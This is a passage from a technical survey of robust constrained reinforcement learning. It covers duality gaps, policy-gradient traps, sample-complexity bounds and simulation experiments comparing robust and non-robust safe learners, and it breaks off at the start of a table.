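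Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps, can get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues construct a problem with only two models and two basic policies. Moving away from the worse policy improves the objective in one model but raises the constrained cost in the other. The two gradients cancel, so no small step helps, although a large one would. They find such a problem for every discount factor $\gamma$, and the loss from getting stuck is at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, or about 1.7 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma=0.9$.

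Memory also becomes useful, even with a rectangular set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* shows this with a two-stage task. The first stage randomly yields a unit of reward or a unit of safety credit, with equal odds in the nominal model. In the second stage the agent chooses which of the two to collect, and its expected credit must be at least 1 in the worst case. An agent that remembers the first stage collects whichever is missing and finishes every run with one of each. An agent without memory must choose credit with a fixed probability. If the adversary can shift the odds by 0.10, this agent can count on an expected credit of only 0.40 from the first stage, so it must choose credit 60 per cent of the time in the second. Its worst-case expected reward is then $0.40+0.40=0.80$ instead of 1. If the odds were known, the agent without memory would also earn an expected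 reward of 1.

### Strong duality and its failure

Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, which means that with the right penalty weight on harm, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Strong duality holds for ordinary constrained MDPs if some policy stays strictly within the limits (Slater's condition). *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* contains a two-state example where it fails in the robust case.

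We can describe it as a machine that earns 1 for each step of work and a safety credit of 1 for each step in an inspection bay. At each working step it either stays at work or tries to enter the bay. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step in the bay the machine returns to work. Let $x$ be the probability with which it tries, and let $\gamma=0.5$. Work suffers most when attempts succeed often, and credit suffers most when they rarely succeed. The worst-case totals are therefore

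$$R(x)=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,x}\quad(q=0.75),\qquad G(x)=\frac{0.125\,x}{0.5+0.0625\,x}\quad(q=0.25).$$

The paper's printed example requires a credit of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than $G(1)=2/9$, so the requirement here is 0.1 instead. The best constrained policy then tries with probability 0.42 and earns 1.727. The best weight on credit is $27/11$ (about 2.45). The table shows the results for three policies at that weight.

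| Probability of trying | Worst-case work | Worst-case credit | Work plus 2.45 × (credit − 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

Replacing the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier gives an optimal value of 1.755, compared with 1.727 for the constrained problem. This gap is under 2 per cent of the reward, but its effect on behaviour is larger. Below a critical multiplier, the best policy is never to enter the bay, and above it, the best policy is to try at every step. No multiplier makes 0.42 the best choice. A learner that fully re-optimises after each change in the multiplier will jump between these extremes, and if training stops at the wrong moment, the resulting machine will never go for inspection. If $q$ is known, the best reward falls linearly as the credit requirement rises, and the gap disappears. The paper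 adds that some methods that adjust the multiplier may still converge despite a gap.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prove that strong duality holds in robust constrained problems under Slater's condition. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of policy. Theirs allows the agent to draw a complete policy at random at the start of each run and follow it until the end. In the inspection example, the agent would draw "always try" with probability 0.45 and "never try" otherwise. Its worst-case credit is $0.45\times2/9=0.1$ and its worst-case work is $0.55\times2+0.45\times1.455\approx1.755$, which equals the value of the priced problem.

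In an ordinary constrained MDP, drawing a policy at random at the start of each run adds nothing, because some policy that randomises step by step visits each state and action as often, on average, as under the draw. When the model is uncertain, the matching policy depends on the model, so no single step-by-step policy can replace the draw. The draw has a drawback for safety because the requirement holds only on average across runs, and more than half of the runs contain no inspection.

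To find such a mixture, Zhang and colleagues set up a repeated game. One player adjusts the penalty for violating the constraints, the other responds with the best policy for that penalty, and the average of the responses converges to a solution. This requires computing the best response, which is the difficult problem with two adversaries. They solve it for one type of uncertainty set, in which an adversary can send the system to any state with probability $\beta$ at each step. They also assume a fail state that ends all reward and violates every constraint. Both adversaries would choose this state because it is the worst outcome for both reward and safety, so the problem reduces to an ordinary one with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.05$, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17.

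This tractable case resembles the route on which a crash destroys the parcel, where a robust reward already gives people some protection. The robust constraint matters most when harm does not reduce the reward, and in that case the method has no efficient way to compute a best response.

### Algorithms that do without a price

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* also introduces an algorithm, RRPO, that uses no multipliers. It builds on CRPO, an earlier method for ordinary constrained problems. If the current policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the next update reduces that violation and ignores the reward. Otherwise the update improves the reward. RRPO evaluates the reward and the constraints under the worst model, and it records the best admissible policy so far so that it does not lose a good policy while oscillating around the limit.

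The bound in the convergence theorem depends on the diameter $D$ of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total-variation distance between two of its models at any state and action. After $T$ iterations, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation are at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $D$. More iterations do not remove the second term. It was missing from the first version of the paper and was added after a discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview exposed an error in the proof.

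With that correction, the theorem does not establish that RRPO is safer than a learner that ignores model error. A nominal constrained learner's violation bound also grows in proportion to the model error, as the formula for $\Delta$ shows, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* concedes that CRPO should have a constant of the same kind.

The paper's experiment favours RRPO. On a 4-by-6 grid, an agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 for stepping onto an obstacle or 0.1 for any other step. Stepping off the grid or onto an obstacle also adds 1 to a separate safety cost, whose expected total must stay below 0.2. Both methods trained in an environment where every move succeeds and were tested in one where the agent sometimes slips. CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles, while RRPO learned a longer path that remains safe when the agent slips. Both methods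 had the limit on safety cost, so the experiment cannot show whether that limit increased the benefit of robustness.

Kitamura and colleagues' 2024 method, which they call EpiRC-PGS, takes a different approach based on the epigraph form of an optimisation problem. This form replaces the objective with a target $y$ and searches for the best target that a policy can reach. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case cost to be minimised and $h(\pi)$ the largest excess over any limit. The inner problem is

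$$\min_\pi\ \max\{\,f(\pi)-y,\ h(\pi)\,\}.$$

If the answer is at most zero, some policy meets the target and all the limits. A binary search then finds the lowest $y$ for which this holds. Each gradient step follows only the larger of the two terms, which was supposed to prevent opposing gradients from cancelling. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the method found a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ worst-case evaluations.

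They have since withdrawn this result in an erratum, because the proof treated a zero weighted average of gradients as equivalent to one of the gradients being zero. When two models tie for the worst, the average can be zero even though neither gradient is. Similarly, the smallest absolute value in the set $\{-1,1\}$ is 1, but in the interval from −1 to 1 it is 0.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that the general claim is false. In their counterexample, which has three states, two models and $\gamma=0.9$, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent with small steps stays near it indefinitely.

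They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP with several limits is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is finite and rectangular. Deciding whether any policy satisfies all the limits is NP-hard under the same conditions. With a single limit, a planner can decide this by solving an ordinary robust MDP that minimises worst-case cost and ignores reward.

Gradient methods do succeed under extra conditions. The traps arise when several models are equally bad for a policy and the policy would have to change in a different way to improve under each. Kitamura and colleagues prove that no such trap exists if each policy has a unique worst transition model, or if one of its worst models gives every action at least as high a cost as the others. Rectangular problems without constraints satisfy the second condition. Penalizing the adversary for moving away from the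 nominal model can enforce the first, but this changes the problem and may weaken the guarantee for models far from the nominal one.

A faster method predates the negative result. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, drop the binary search and minimise

$$\max\{\,f(\pi)/\lambda,\ h(\pi)+\xi\,\}$$

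with a large fixed $\lambda$. The method works on the worst violation until the limits hold and then turns to the objective. If the optimal policy stays below every limit by a known margin $\xi$, their theorem promises no violation and a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. Without that margin, the number rises to about $1/\varepsilon^4$ and the violation can be as large as $\varepsilon$.

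The theorem needs two further assumptions. The first is that a single policy solves the combined problem from every starting state. This is demanding because the best way to spend a safety allowance usually depends on where the run began. The second is that, for some $\beta<1$, $\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ for every model $p$ in the set, where $\hat p$ is the nominal model. This prevents any model in the set from raising a transition probability by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. It is much stricter than the description Ganguly and colleagues give, which is that the nominal model must give some probability to every event that is possible in the set. At $\gamma=0.9$, a nominal skid probability of 0.05 may rise to just under 0.056, whereas the robot's set allowed 0.15. At $\gamma=0.99$, the ceiling is about 0.0505.

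If both this theorem and the hardness result are correct, the assumptions must exclude the hard cases (unless P = NP). They also exclude most uncertainty sets that a safety engineer would want. The method still did well in tests where Ganguly and colleagues neither enforced the assumption about transition probabilities nor used a known margin. On four small benchmarks it finished in 49 to 177 seconds, compared with 190 to 620 seconds for EpiRC-PGS, and in a simulated river with six islands it was the only tested method that satisfied the limit.

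None of this weakens the two-step guarantee, because checking a finished policy is much easier than finding a good one. For the common rectangular sets, an evaluator can efficiently compute a given policy's worst-case cost. If that cost is at most $d$, the guarantee applies however the policy was found, even by a training algorithm with no convergence theorem.

### How much data the guarantees require

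The results so far are stated in iterations and assume accurate worst-case values. Sample-complexity bounds are stated in the observations needed to estimate those values. The table compares bounds for tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per run, leaving out constants and logarithms. Liu, Li and Yang count whole runs, so the table multiplies their figures by $H$. Here $\zeta$ is how far the safest policy stays under the limit.

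| Source | Problem | Data | Observed transitions | Violation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Li and Yang | Ordinary constrained MDP | The agent's own runs | $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Up to $\varepsilon$ |
| Liu, Li and Yang | Ordinary constrained MDP | The agent's own runs | $SAH^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | None |
| *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* | Robust constrained MDP | Queries to a simulator | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | Up to $\varepsilon$ |

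When both the robust and the ordinary bound allow a small violation, the robust bound is larger by a factor of $H$, or 50 for a task of 50 steps. It also assumes a more convenient source of data, a simulator that can start from any state on request. The robust figure is only an upper bound, so this does not prove that robustness needs more data. For robust problems without constraints, later work on a closely related setting removed one factor of $H$. The ordinary bound matches the known minimum for problems without any constraint, so a limit that tolerates small violations adds almost nothing to the data needed, while ruling out violations altogether adds a lot.

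The two bounds also measure different things. Liu, Li and Yang's agent learns in the environment where it will operate, so more data improves its knowledge of that environment. The robust learner collects data from the nominal simulator, so more queries improve only its knowledge of the simulator. Only the uncertainty set can account for the difference between the simulator and reality.

Another reason for caution about the robust bound is how its algorithm enforces the safety requirement. The algorithm stores the remaining requirement as part of the state, which gives it the memory that robust constrained problems need. But it then enforces that requirement separately at each state it reaches, although the original limit applies only to the average over runs. Suppose half of all runs lead to a dead end with no safety credit, while in the other half the agent can choose between 1 unit of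 credit and 1 unit of reward. If the required average is 0.5, taking the credit at every opportunity meets it exactly. The algorithm as printed requires only 0.5 in the good half and drops the requirement at the dead end, so its average is 0.25. The proof treats dead ends as very rare, and the bound probably needs that as an explicit condition.

### When no policy is admissible

Enlarging the uncertainty set makes the guarantee cover more possible environments, but it also raises the worst-case cost of policies. Beyond some size, no policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit. In the inspection example, the best guaranteed credit is 0.4 if attempts succeed at least half of the time, but 0.22 if they may succeed as rarely as one time in four. A requirement of 0.3 can therefore be met with the smaller set but not with the larger one.

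The hospital robot has the same problem if its limit is 0.03 skids per delivery. It could meet that limit on the nominal model, but under the worst model it skids with probability 0.035 even when it takes the corner slowly, so no mixture of speeds meets the limit. The real floor may be safe at low speed, but the robot has too little data to show it.

When no admissible policy exists, algorithms respond differently. A Lagrangian method with an accurate worst-case cost keeps raising the penalty on violations and ends up minimising harm. Ganguly and colleagues' method also concentrates on the worst violation. RRPO never finds an admissible policy to store, unless its tolerance is large enough for a violating policy to count as admissible. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* maximises reward alone in any state where no action can meet the remaining requirement,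 which is the opposite of what a safety engineer would expect. The theorems give no basis for choosing among these responses, because they assume that an admissible policy exists. A designer has to specify separately what the system should do when there is none, such as stop, ask for help or take the least harmful action.

More data can sometimes restore admissibility. Lowering the worst-case skid rate at low speed from 0.035 to 0.03 requires shrinking the radius there from 0.05 to 0.04. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so the robot needs about 56 per cent more slow trips, if the estimated skid rate stays at 0.01.

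## Simulation experiments that add robustness to constrained learners

A guarantee for a finished policy requires computing its worst-case cost, which is rarely possible for a neural network that controls a simulated robot. The uncertainty set is also often a guess. Researchers therefore measure the effect of robustness in experiments. They train one learner with a cost limit in the nominal simulator and another with the same limit and some form of robustness, then run both in simulators with altered physics. Because both learners have the same limit, the comparison shows what robustness adds to a constraint.

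### The first tests

Russel and colleagues tested their 2020 method on a simulated shop that orders stock to meet random demand. They drew 100 sample transitions for each state and action and built an $L_1$ set from them. The robust learner with a constraint earned a higher expected return than the robust learner without one, and a learner with neither robustness nor a constraint earned slightly more than both. The constrained robust learner's advantage over the unconstrained one is odd, because a constraint only removes options and can't raise the best achievable worst-case return. The gain must come from imperfect training or from the difference between the worst-case return that the learner maximised and the return in the test. Russel and colleagues reported no constraint costs, so the test provides no evidence about safety.

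The sequel, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021), kept the method and added a reward bonus for moving towards a stable state. Its main algorithm still uses a single worst-case model, the one that is worst for reward. A variant in the appendix picks the model that is worst for reward and weighted cost together, an idea Bossens later tested in more detail.

### Separating robust constraints from robust reward

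Mankowitz and colleagues ran the most informative of the early experiments, because they made the constraint and the reward robust separately. They used six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In three, a cart swings up a pole, and they altered the damping of the slider, the damping of the joint or the mass of the pole. In two, a two-legged walker has a longer or shorter torso, or longer or shorter thighs, than in the nominal simulator. In the last, a four-legged robot has longer shins. A step incurs a cost when, for example, one of the walker's joints turns too fast. The limit on the average cost per step is 0.1 for the walker, 0.115 for the cart and 0.7 for the four-legged robot.

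The uncertainty set contained only three simulators, the nominal one and two altered ones. The learners acted only in the nominal simulator, but after each action they also computed the next state in the other two. A robust constraint then used the highest of the three estimates of future cost, and a robust reward used the lowest estimate of future return. The worst simulator can change from one step to the next, as in Iyengar's dynamic model.

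The table gives averages over all six tasks and all the test simulators, with five training runs per learner. Every learner in the table has a cost limit, and the highest possible reward is 1000. D4PG and DMPO are standard algorithms for continuous control.

| What is robust | Reward, D4PG | Excess cost, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Excess cost, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
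| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making both the reward and the constraint robust nearly halved the excess over the limit. The robust constraint alone produced 92 per cent of that reduction with D4PG and 79 per cent with DMPO. These percentages use unrounded figures recovered from the penalised returns that the paper also lists. Robust reward mainly raised reward, by 35 points with D4PG and 87 with DMPO, and the combination gained roughly the sum of the two separate gains.

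The remaining average excess of 0.10 is still large, about equal to the entire limit on five of the six tasks. The best learners were therefore safer than the others but still not safe by the designers' standard. The figures also vary considerably, with a spread of about 0.05 on each excess, and with D4PG the gain in reward is smaller than its spread. However, both algorithms show the same pattern, which makes it more credible.

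Each test changed the same physical parameter as in training, but often by more. The walker trained with torso lengths of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, then had to walk with torsos of 0.42 to 0.57. Across the six tasks, 39 of the 55 test values lie outside the training range. The two-step guarantee doesn't apply to those values, so the improvement is evidence that robustness can extend somewhat beyond the chosen set. But no learner was tested on changes to a parameter that had stayed fixed in its training, so a walker trained with different torso lengths may still fall over if its motors respond late.

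Mankowitz and colleagues also examined the Lagrange multiplier in the task with altered thighs. Without a robust constraint, it fell quickly to zero because the policy met its limit in the nominal simulator, and the constraint then had no influence. The same policies violated the limit badly in the test. With a robust constraint, the multiplier stayed above zero because the worst-case cost estimate still exceeded the limit even when the nominal cost was within it.

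A milder variant kept the constraint robust but used the average return over the three simulators instead of the lowest. With D4PG, it reached a reward of 723 and an excess of 0.12, close to the fully robust learner's results, but it did worse under large perturbations.

### Better ways to find the worst case

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, objected to how both groups updated their policies. The earlier methods estimate a policy's worst-case value, then update the policy with a formula meant for a fixed transition model. But the worst-case model changes with the policy, so the update may not improve the worst-case value. Wang, Miao and Zou instead follow the gradient of a smoothed worst-case value.

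They compared it with the earlier approach and with a non-robust constrained learner on three small problems: randomly generated MDPs, a frozen lake with holes on an 8-by-8 grid, and a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The adversary could replace the nominal transition with any other, with probability 0.2 in one version and 0.3 in another. These uncertainty sets are large, since crossing the lake from corner to corner takes at least 14 moves, and the chance that the adversary disturbs none of them is about 4 per cent in the first version and under 1 per cent in the second.

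Both robust methods met the constraint in the worst case, and the new one earned more reward than the old one. The non-robust learner earned the most reward but violated the constraint. Wang and colleagues attribute its extra reward to the violation.

This experiment tests optimisation more than safety. The evaluation used the same worst case as the training, and only the non-robust learner had not trained against it. The constraint also has little to do with harm, since it sets a minimum for a second score made up mostly of random numbers assigned to states and actions. The 30 repetitions behind each curve are repeated evaluations of a policy and seem to involve only one training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

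Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, identified three faults in the method of Russel and colleagues. First, the method protects either the reward or the constraint, but not the combined objective that the learner maximises. Second, it trains the learner on the worst case from the first episode, when even the nominal task may be too hard. Third, it updates the worst case abruptly. If the value estimates wrongly mark one state as the worst, the adversary immediately raises the chance of reaching that state from everywhere, and the learner then gathers experience in an environment that may soon change again.

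The first remedy is a robust Lagrangian, with a single adversary that minimises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Such an adversary can miss violations when $\lambda$ is small, and Bossens starts $\lambda$ at 1 on the grid tasks. The second remedy is a trained adversary, a separate neural network that generates the transitions. It starts as a copy of the nominal model, and small gradient steps make its transitions harsher while the learner improves. A penalty keeps it within the $L_1$ radius. Bossens computes this penalty at randomly drawn states and actions, because an adversary penalised only on the states it visits could reduce its penalty by steering the learner towards states where it deviates little from the nominal model.

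The experiments use the stock-ordering problem, with nine patterns of demand, and two 5-by-5 grids with costly cells between start and goal. In the first grid, moves fail with varying probability in one test, and some moves lead to unexpected cells in the other. In the second grid, moves fail at random in one test, and half of all moves fail in a harmful direction in the other. Each learner trained 20 times and then ran 50 times in every test condition. The score is the return minus 500 times the excess over the cost limit.

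| Test | Not robust | Robust reward | Robust constraint | Robust Lagrangian | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | −3977 | −3843 | −7812 | 32 | −3059 |
| Grid 1, failed moves | −134 | −4826 | −200 | −191 | −77 |
| Grid 1, shifted moves | −124 | −4751 | −735 | −274 | −72 |
| Grid 2, failed moves | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 |
| Grid 2, harmful failures | −1682 | −1825 | −1259 | −1451 | −1437 |

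Among the robust learners, only the one with a trained adversary did better than the non-robust learner in all five tests, and outside the first grid its lead was smaller than the spread between runs. The other robust learners did worse than the non-robust one in more than half of their tests. This may be partly because the non-robust learner seems to have trained directly on the simulator that generated the data, while the robust learners trained on sets estimated from a limited sample of those data.

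Robust constraints alone gave the best result on the second grid but the worst of any constrained learner in stock ordering, so they don't account for most of the benefit in these experiments. The size of the uncertainty set probably matters. On the first grid, Bossens estimated the model from 100 episodes, and the adversary could move up to 35 per cent of the probability of each transition. On the second grid, the estimate used 10,000 episodes, the adversary could move at most about 4 per cent, and training went smoothly with every method. The grids also differ in layout, costs and episode length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the set's size.

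The last row shows a limit of robust training. The learners on the second grid prepared for failures on at most about 4 per cent of moves but faced them on half. If each step loses 1 point, as the scores on the first grid suggest, time accounts for at most 100 of the 1259 points that the best learner lost. Robustness reduced the harm, but the remaining points imply that this learner still exceeded its limit of about 0.63 by an average of at least 2.3.

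These tests are among the larger ones, with 1,000 runs per condition, but they still provide little information about rare accidents. An accident that happens on average once in a thousand runs has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a sample of that size.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) presents another algorithm, RCPO, which handles large and continuous state spaces. It has theoretical guarantees on worst-case reward improvement and constraint violation at each training iteration, which are useful when training may stop early. Sun and colleagues also report that RCPO was effective on a set of constrained tasks.

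### Limiting the worst moment

All of these methods limit an average or a total. A crane that sways gently all day can have the same total cost as one that hits a building once. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost that occurs during a run instead. They estimate this peak backwards from later states:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,c(s)+\gamma\max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb E[V(s')]\big\}.$$

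Apart from a small weight on the current cost, the estimate for a state is the larger of its own cost and the expected peak cost from the next state on.

In a deterministic world this recursion limits the peak. When outcomes are random, the expectation inside it averages over them, so the peak in a single run can exceed the limit. Suppose a robot starts in a harmless state and has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a permanent state with cost 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ the estimated peak is $0.99\times0.05\approx0.05$. A limit of 0.1 permits this policy, although the peak is 1 in one run out of twenty. A robust version that allows for a 15 per cent chance would reject it, because the estimate rises to about 0.15.

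Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also show that strong duality can fail for peak costs, even when the model is known. In their example, an agent can stop for a reward of 4, or stay for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5 per step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. An agent without memory must therefore stop with a probability of at least 0.2 at every step, so it earns at most 25.7. The Lagrangian problem has a value of 64.8. (The printed proof has a sign error, but correcting it gives the same value.) An agent that decides once at the start, and then stays forever with probability 0.8, would earn this amount. After an agent has stayed for one step, its peak cost can't rise further, so the memoryless agent's later chances of stopping reduce its reward without making it safer.

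For this reason they adapt the method of Ganguly and colleagues instead of adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. They add robustness by varying gravity at random in the training simulator and by including a penalty in the value estimates that accounts for the worst model in a set around the simulated one.

The main test uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The cost is the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeds 0.5, and it may never rise above 0.1. The robust learner trained with random changes to gravity at a noise level of 2.0, roughly a fifth of normal gravity, and was tested at 1.5. Three other learners trained at normal gravity: one that limited total cost, an earlier peak-cost method, and the new method without robustness.

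All four stayed within their limits during training, and the robust learner earned less than the others trained with a peak limit. In the test it earned the most, with a peak below 0.1. The paper shows the results as curves and doesn't give the number of training runs.

The evidence for safety is weaker than this result suggests. The test noise was milder than the training noise, and none of the competing learners had been trained with altered gravity. The robust learner also differed from the non-robust version in both the varied gravity and the penalty. Varying a simulator's physics during training is a common technique called domain randomisation, and it may account for the whole improvement. Testing a learner with varied gravity and no penalty would have shown whether it did.

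The cost depends only on the torque that the controller commands. A limiter that caps torque at 0.6 would satisfy the constraint under any gravity, with no robust training. The experiment therefore doesn't test for the main danger of model error, which is that an action that was safe in the simulator has harmful effects elsewhere.

In a second experiment, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it strays more than 1 unit from the centre or ends the run early. The test was harder than the training, with gravity noise of 2.0 instead of 0.5. The robust learner's peak cost was zero, but the same method without robustness also stayed under its limit in the test. Only the learner with a limit on total cost exceeded its limit. In this case, the choice of what to limit mattered more for meeting the limit than robustness did.

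### What robustness costs in reward

A standard objection to robust methods is that they are over-conservative, giving up reward to guard against models that will never occur. The next table shows the constrained learner alongside its robust version in the experiments where the sources report the outcome clearly enough to compare them.

| Study and test | Training set | Training runs | Effect on the constraint | Effect on test reward |
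|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues, constraint robust | 3 simulators | 5 | Excess falls by 37 to 42% | Rises by 2 to 13% |
| Mankowitz and colleagues, both robust | 3 simulators | 5 | Excess falls by 45 to 47% | Rises by 9 to 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 or 30% of each transition | Apparently 1 | Worst-case limit holds instead of failing | Falls |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Gravity noise of 2.0 | Not stated | Peak stays within limit | Highest of four learners |

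The percentages can't be averaged because the studies measure cost differently. Still, a loss of reward is clearly not inevitable. When the physics changes, a policy tuned to one simulator can fail at its task, losing reward as well as breaking its limit. The robust policy may then do better on both. The small grid on which RRPO learned to keep its distance from obstacles also illustrates how caution can help once an agent starts to slip.

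These gains were measured under altered physics, where robustness should help. They don't measure how much reward is lost to robustness when the nominal model is right. The lower training returns on HalfCheetah give some idea of that loss, but the training simulator varied gravity, so the returns reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the policy's caution. An operator who expects the nominal model to be nearly right most of the time would want to know the reward under both nominal and altered physics, and roughly how often each occurs.

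Some robust learners were also clearly too cautious. In the thigh-length task, Mankowitz and colleagues' robust learners kept their cost far below the limit even in the test, and the paper describes the solution as possibly over-conservative. The robust-constraint learner on Bossens's first grid was a more extreme case. In every run of the test with failed moves, it met its limit by avoiding the costly cells but never reached the goal, so it scored −200, the score for using up all 200 steps. The learner with a trained adversary faced a set of the same size and found a path to the goal that respected the limit, so the failure came from how training introduced the worst case rather than from the set alone.

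A single combined score can hide which kind of failure occurred. On the same test, the trained adversary beat the non-robust learner by 57 points. The score penalizes each step by 1 point and each unit of constraint violation by 500, so the difference could mean 57 extra steps or an extra violation of 0.11. Someone who cares more about collisions than delays needs the two numbers separately, and changing the weight can change the ranking.

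### A tighter limit as a baseline

Comparing a robust learner's reward with that of a learner that breaks its limit also exaggerates how much reward is lost to robustness, because the violation may have earned the extra reward. A fairer comparison would be with a non-robust learner given a stricter limit, chosen so that its violation in the test matches the robust learner's. None of the comparisons above includes such a learner.

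In the simplest cases, such a learner could make robustness unnecessary. Under a robust limit of 0.10 skids per delivery, the delivery robot takes its corner fast on 57 per cent of deliveries. If the designer keeps the nominal model and lowers the limit to 0.0326, the robot behaves identically and causes the same worst-case harm. This margin is much smaller than the uniform margin that a theorem can justify, but an engineer with a few test simulators could find it by trial and error.

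Lowering the limit is not enough when policies with the same nominal cost react differently to model error. If two routes both have a nominal hazard of 0.05, but the worst-case hazard is 0.06 on one and 0.15 on the other, a robust constraint can separate them and a limit on the nominal hazard cannot. It would be easy to test whether simulated robots face many choices like this by training the non-robust learner at several limits, plotting its test reward against its test violation, and checking whether the robust learner lies above the curve. Mankowitz and colleagues' thigh-length task would be a good place to start. The multiplier there had dropped to zero, so the original limit was no longer restraining the non-robust learner, and a stricter one might have produced a good part of the improvement that robustness did.

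## Do experiments show that constraints amplify the benefit of robustness?

Every learner in Mankowitz and colleagues' main comparison had a cost limit, so their results can't show how much robustness would have reduced violations without one. Measuring whether the limit changes the benefit of robustness requires ordinary and robust learners, each trained with and without the limit. All four must be tested under the same altered physics and scored on the same measure of harm, even though two of them were not trained to avoid that harm.

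The experiment also needs more training runs than a comparison of two learners. The interaction is the difference between two benefits, so random variation in all four learners affects it. If the variation is similar across learners, measuring the interaction as precisely as a single benefit takes twice as many runs of each learner. With four learners instead of two, that is four times as many runs in total.

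### A four-way comparison

Bossens and Nitanda trained all four kinds of learner to compare training algorithms, but their tables also contain enough data to calculate the interaction. They used three algorithms: a Monte Carlo policy-gradient method; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard way to train neural-network policies; and mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), on which their own method builds.

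The robust version with a limit repeats three steps. It first improves the policy by

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,Q_\lambda(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_\lambda(s,a)$ is the expected future reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, under the adversary's current model. This step favours better actions but keeps the new policy close to the old one. If two actions are equally likely, their values differ by 1 and $\eta=1$, the probability of the better action rises from 50 to 73 per cent. With neural networks, the algorithm approximates the step by gradient ascent.

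The adversary then shifts the parameters $\xi$ of the transition model in the direction that lowers the same weighted value $V_\lambda$, and clips them so that they stay in the uncertainty set:

$$\xi_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\xi_k-\eta_p\nabla_\xi V_\lambda(\pi_{k+1},\xi_k)\big).$$

Finally, the algorithm measures the cost in new episodes and adjusts the multiplier. An "augmented" variant of MDPO also adds the latest measured excess to the multiplier, so the policy is corrected sooner after a violation. A robust learner without a limit follows the same procedure with $\lambda=0$. Its adversary tries to lower only the reward, so adding a limit changes both the adversary's objective and the learner's.

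In the first of the three tasks, a cart balances a pole and has a limit on its speed. The cost at each step is the speed minus 0.15, and the discounted total must not exceed zero. The adversary can change the cart's position and the pole's angle by up to 0.5 per cent at each step, and the speeds of both by up to 5 per cent. These errors compound, so without correction a speed that grows by 5 per cent a step is about eleven times as high after 50 steps. But the adversary trains on episodes of at most 10 steps, while the learner's last up to 100, so it may not learn to cause harm that builds up slowly.

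The second task is to buy and sell stock of one product, with a limit that discourages large transactions and negative stock. The third task has three products and three limits, under which no product's stock should go negative and no sale should exceed half the available stock.

Bossens and Nitanda tested the learners by moving the parameters from their nominal values to the edges of the uncertainty set in eleven stages, in every combination of directions. This gave 176 conditions on the cart task, and ten trained copies of each learner ran 100 times in each condition. All the conditions lie within the uncertainty set that the robust learners were trained to handle.

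### Separating violations from reward

Bossens and Nitanda summarise each learner by its return $R$ and its penalised return,

$$R_{\text{pen}}=R-\lambda_{\max}\sum_j\max(0,\,C_j),$$

where $C_j$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds limit $j$. The weight $\lambda_{\max}$, which is also the cap on the multiplier, is 50 for the cart and 500 for the single product. This score mixes reward with safety, but the two averages together separate them: $(R-R_{\text{pen}})/\lambda_{\max}$ is the average excess over the limit. After short training on the cart, for example, MDPO with neither robustness nor a limit had a return of 62.1 and a penalised return of −567.7, so its average excess was $629.8/50\approx12.6$.

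The next table gives each learner's excess, calculated this way, except in the rows for three products, which give the penalty itself in thousands of points. The interaction is the amount by which robustness reduces the excess or penalty when there is a limit, minus the amount by which it does so without one.

| Task and training steps | Algorithm | Neither | Robustness only | Limit only | Both | Interaction |
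|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
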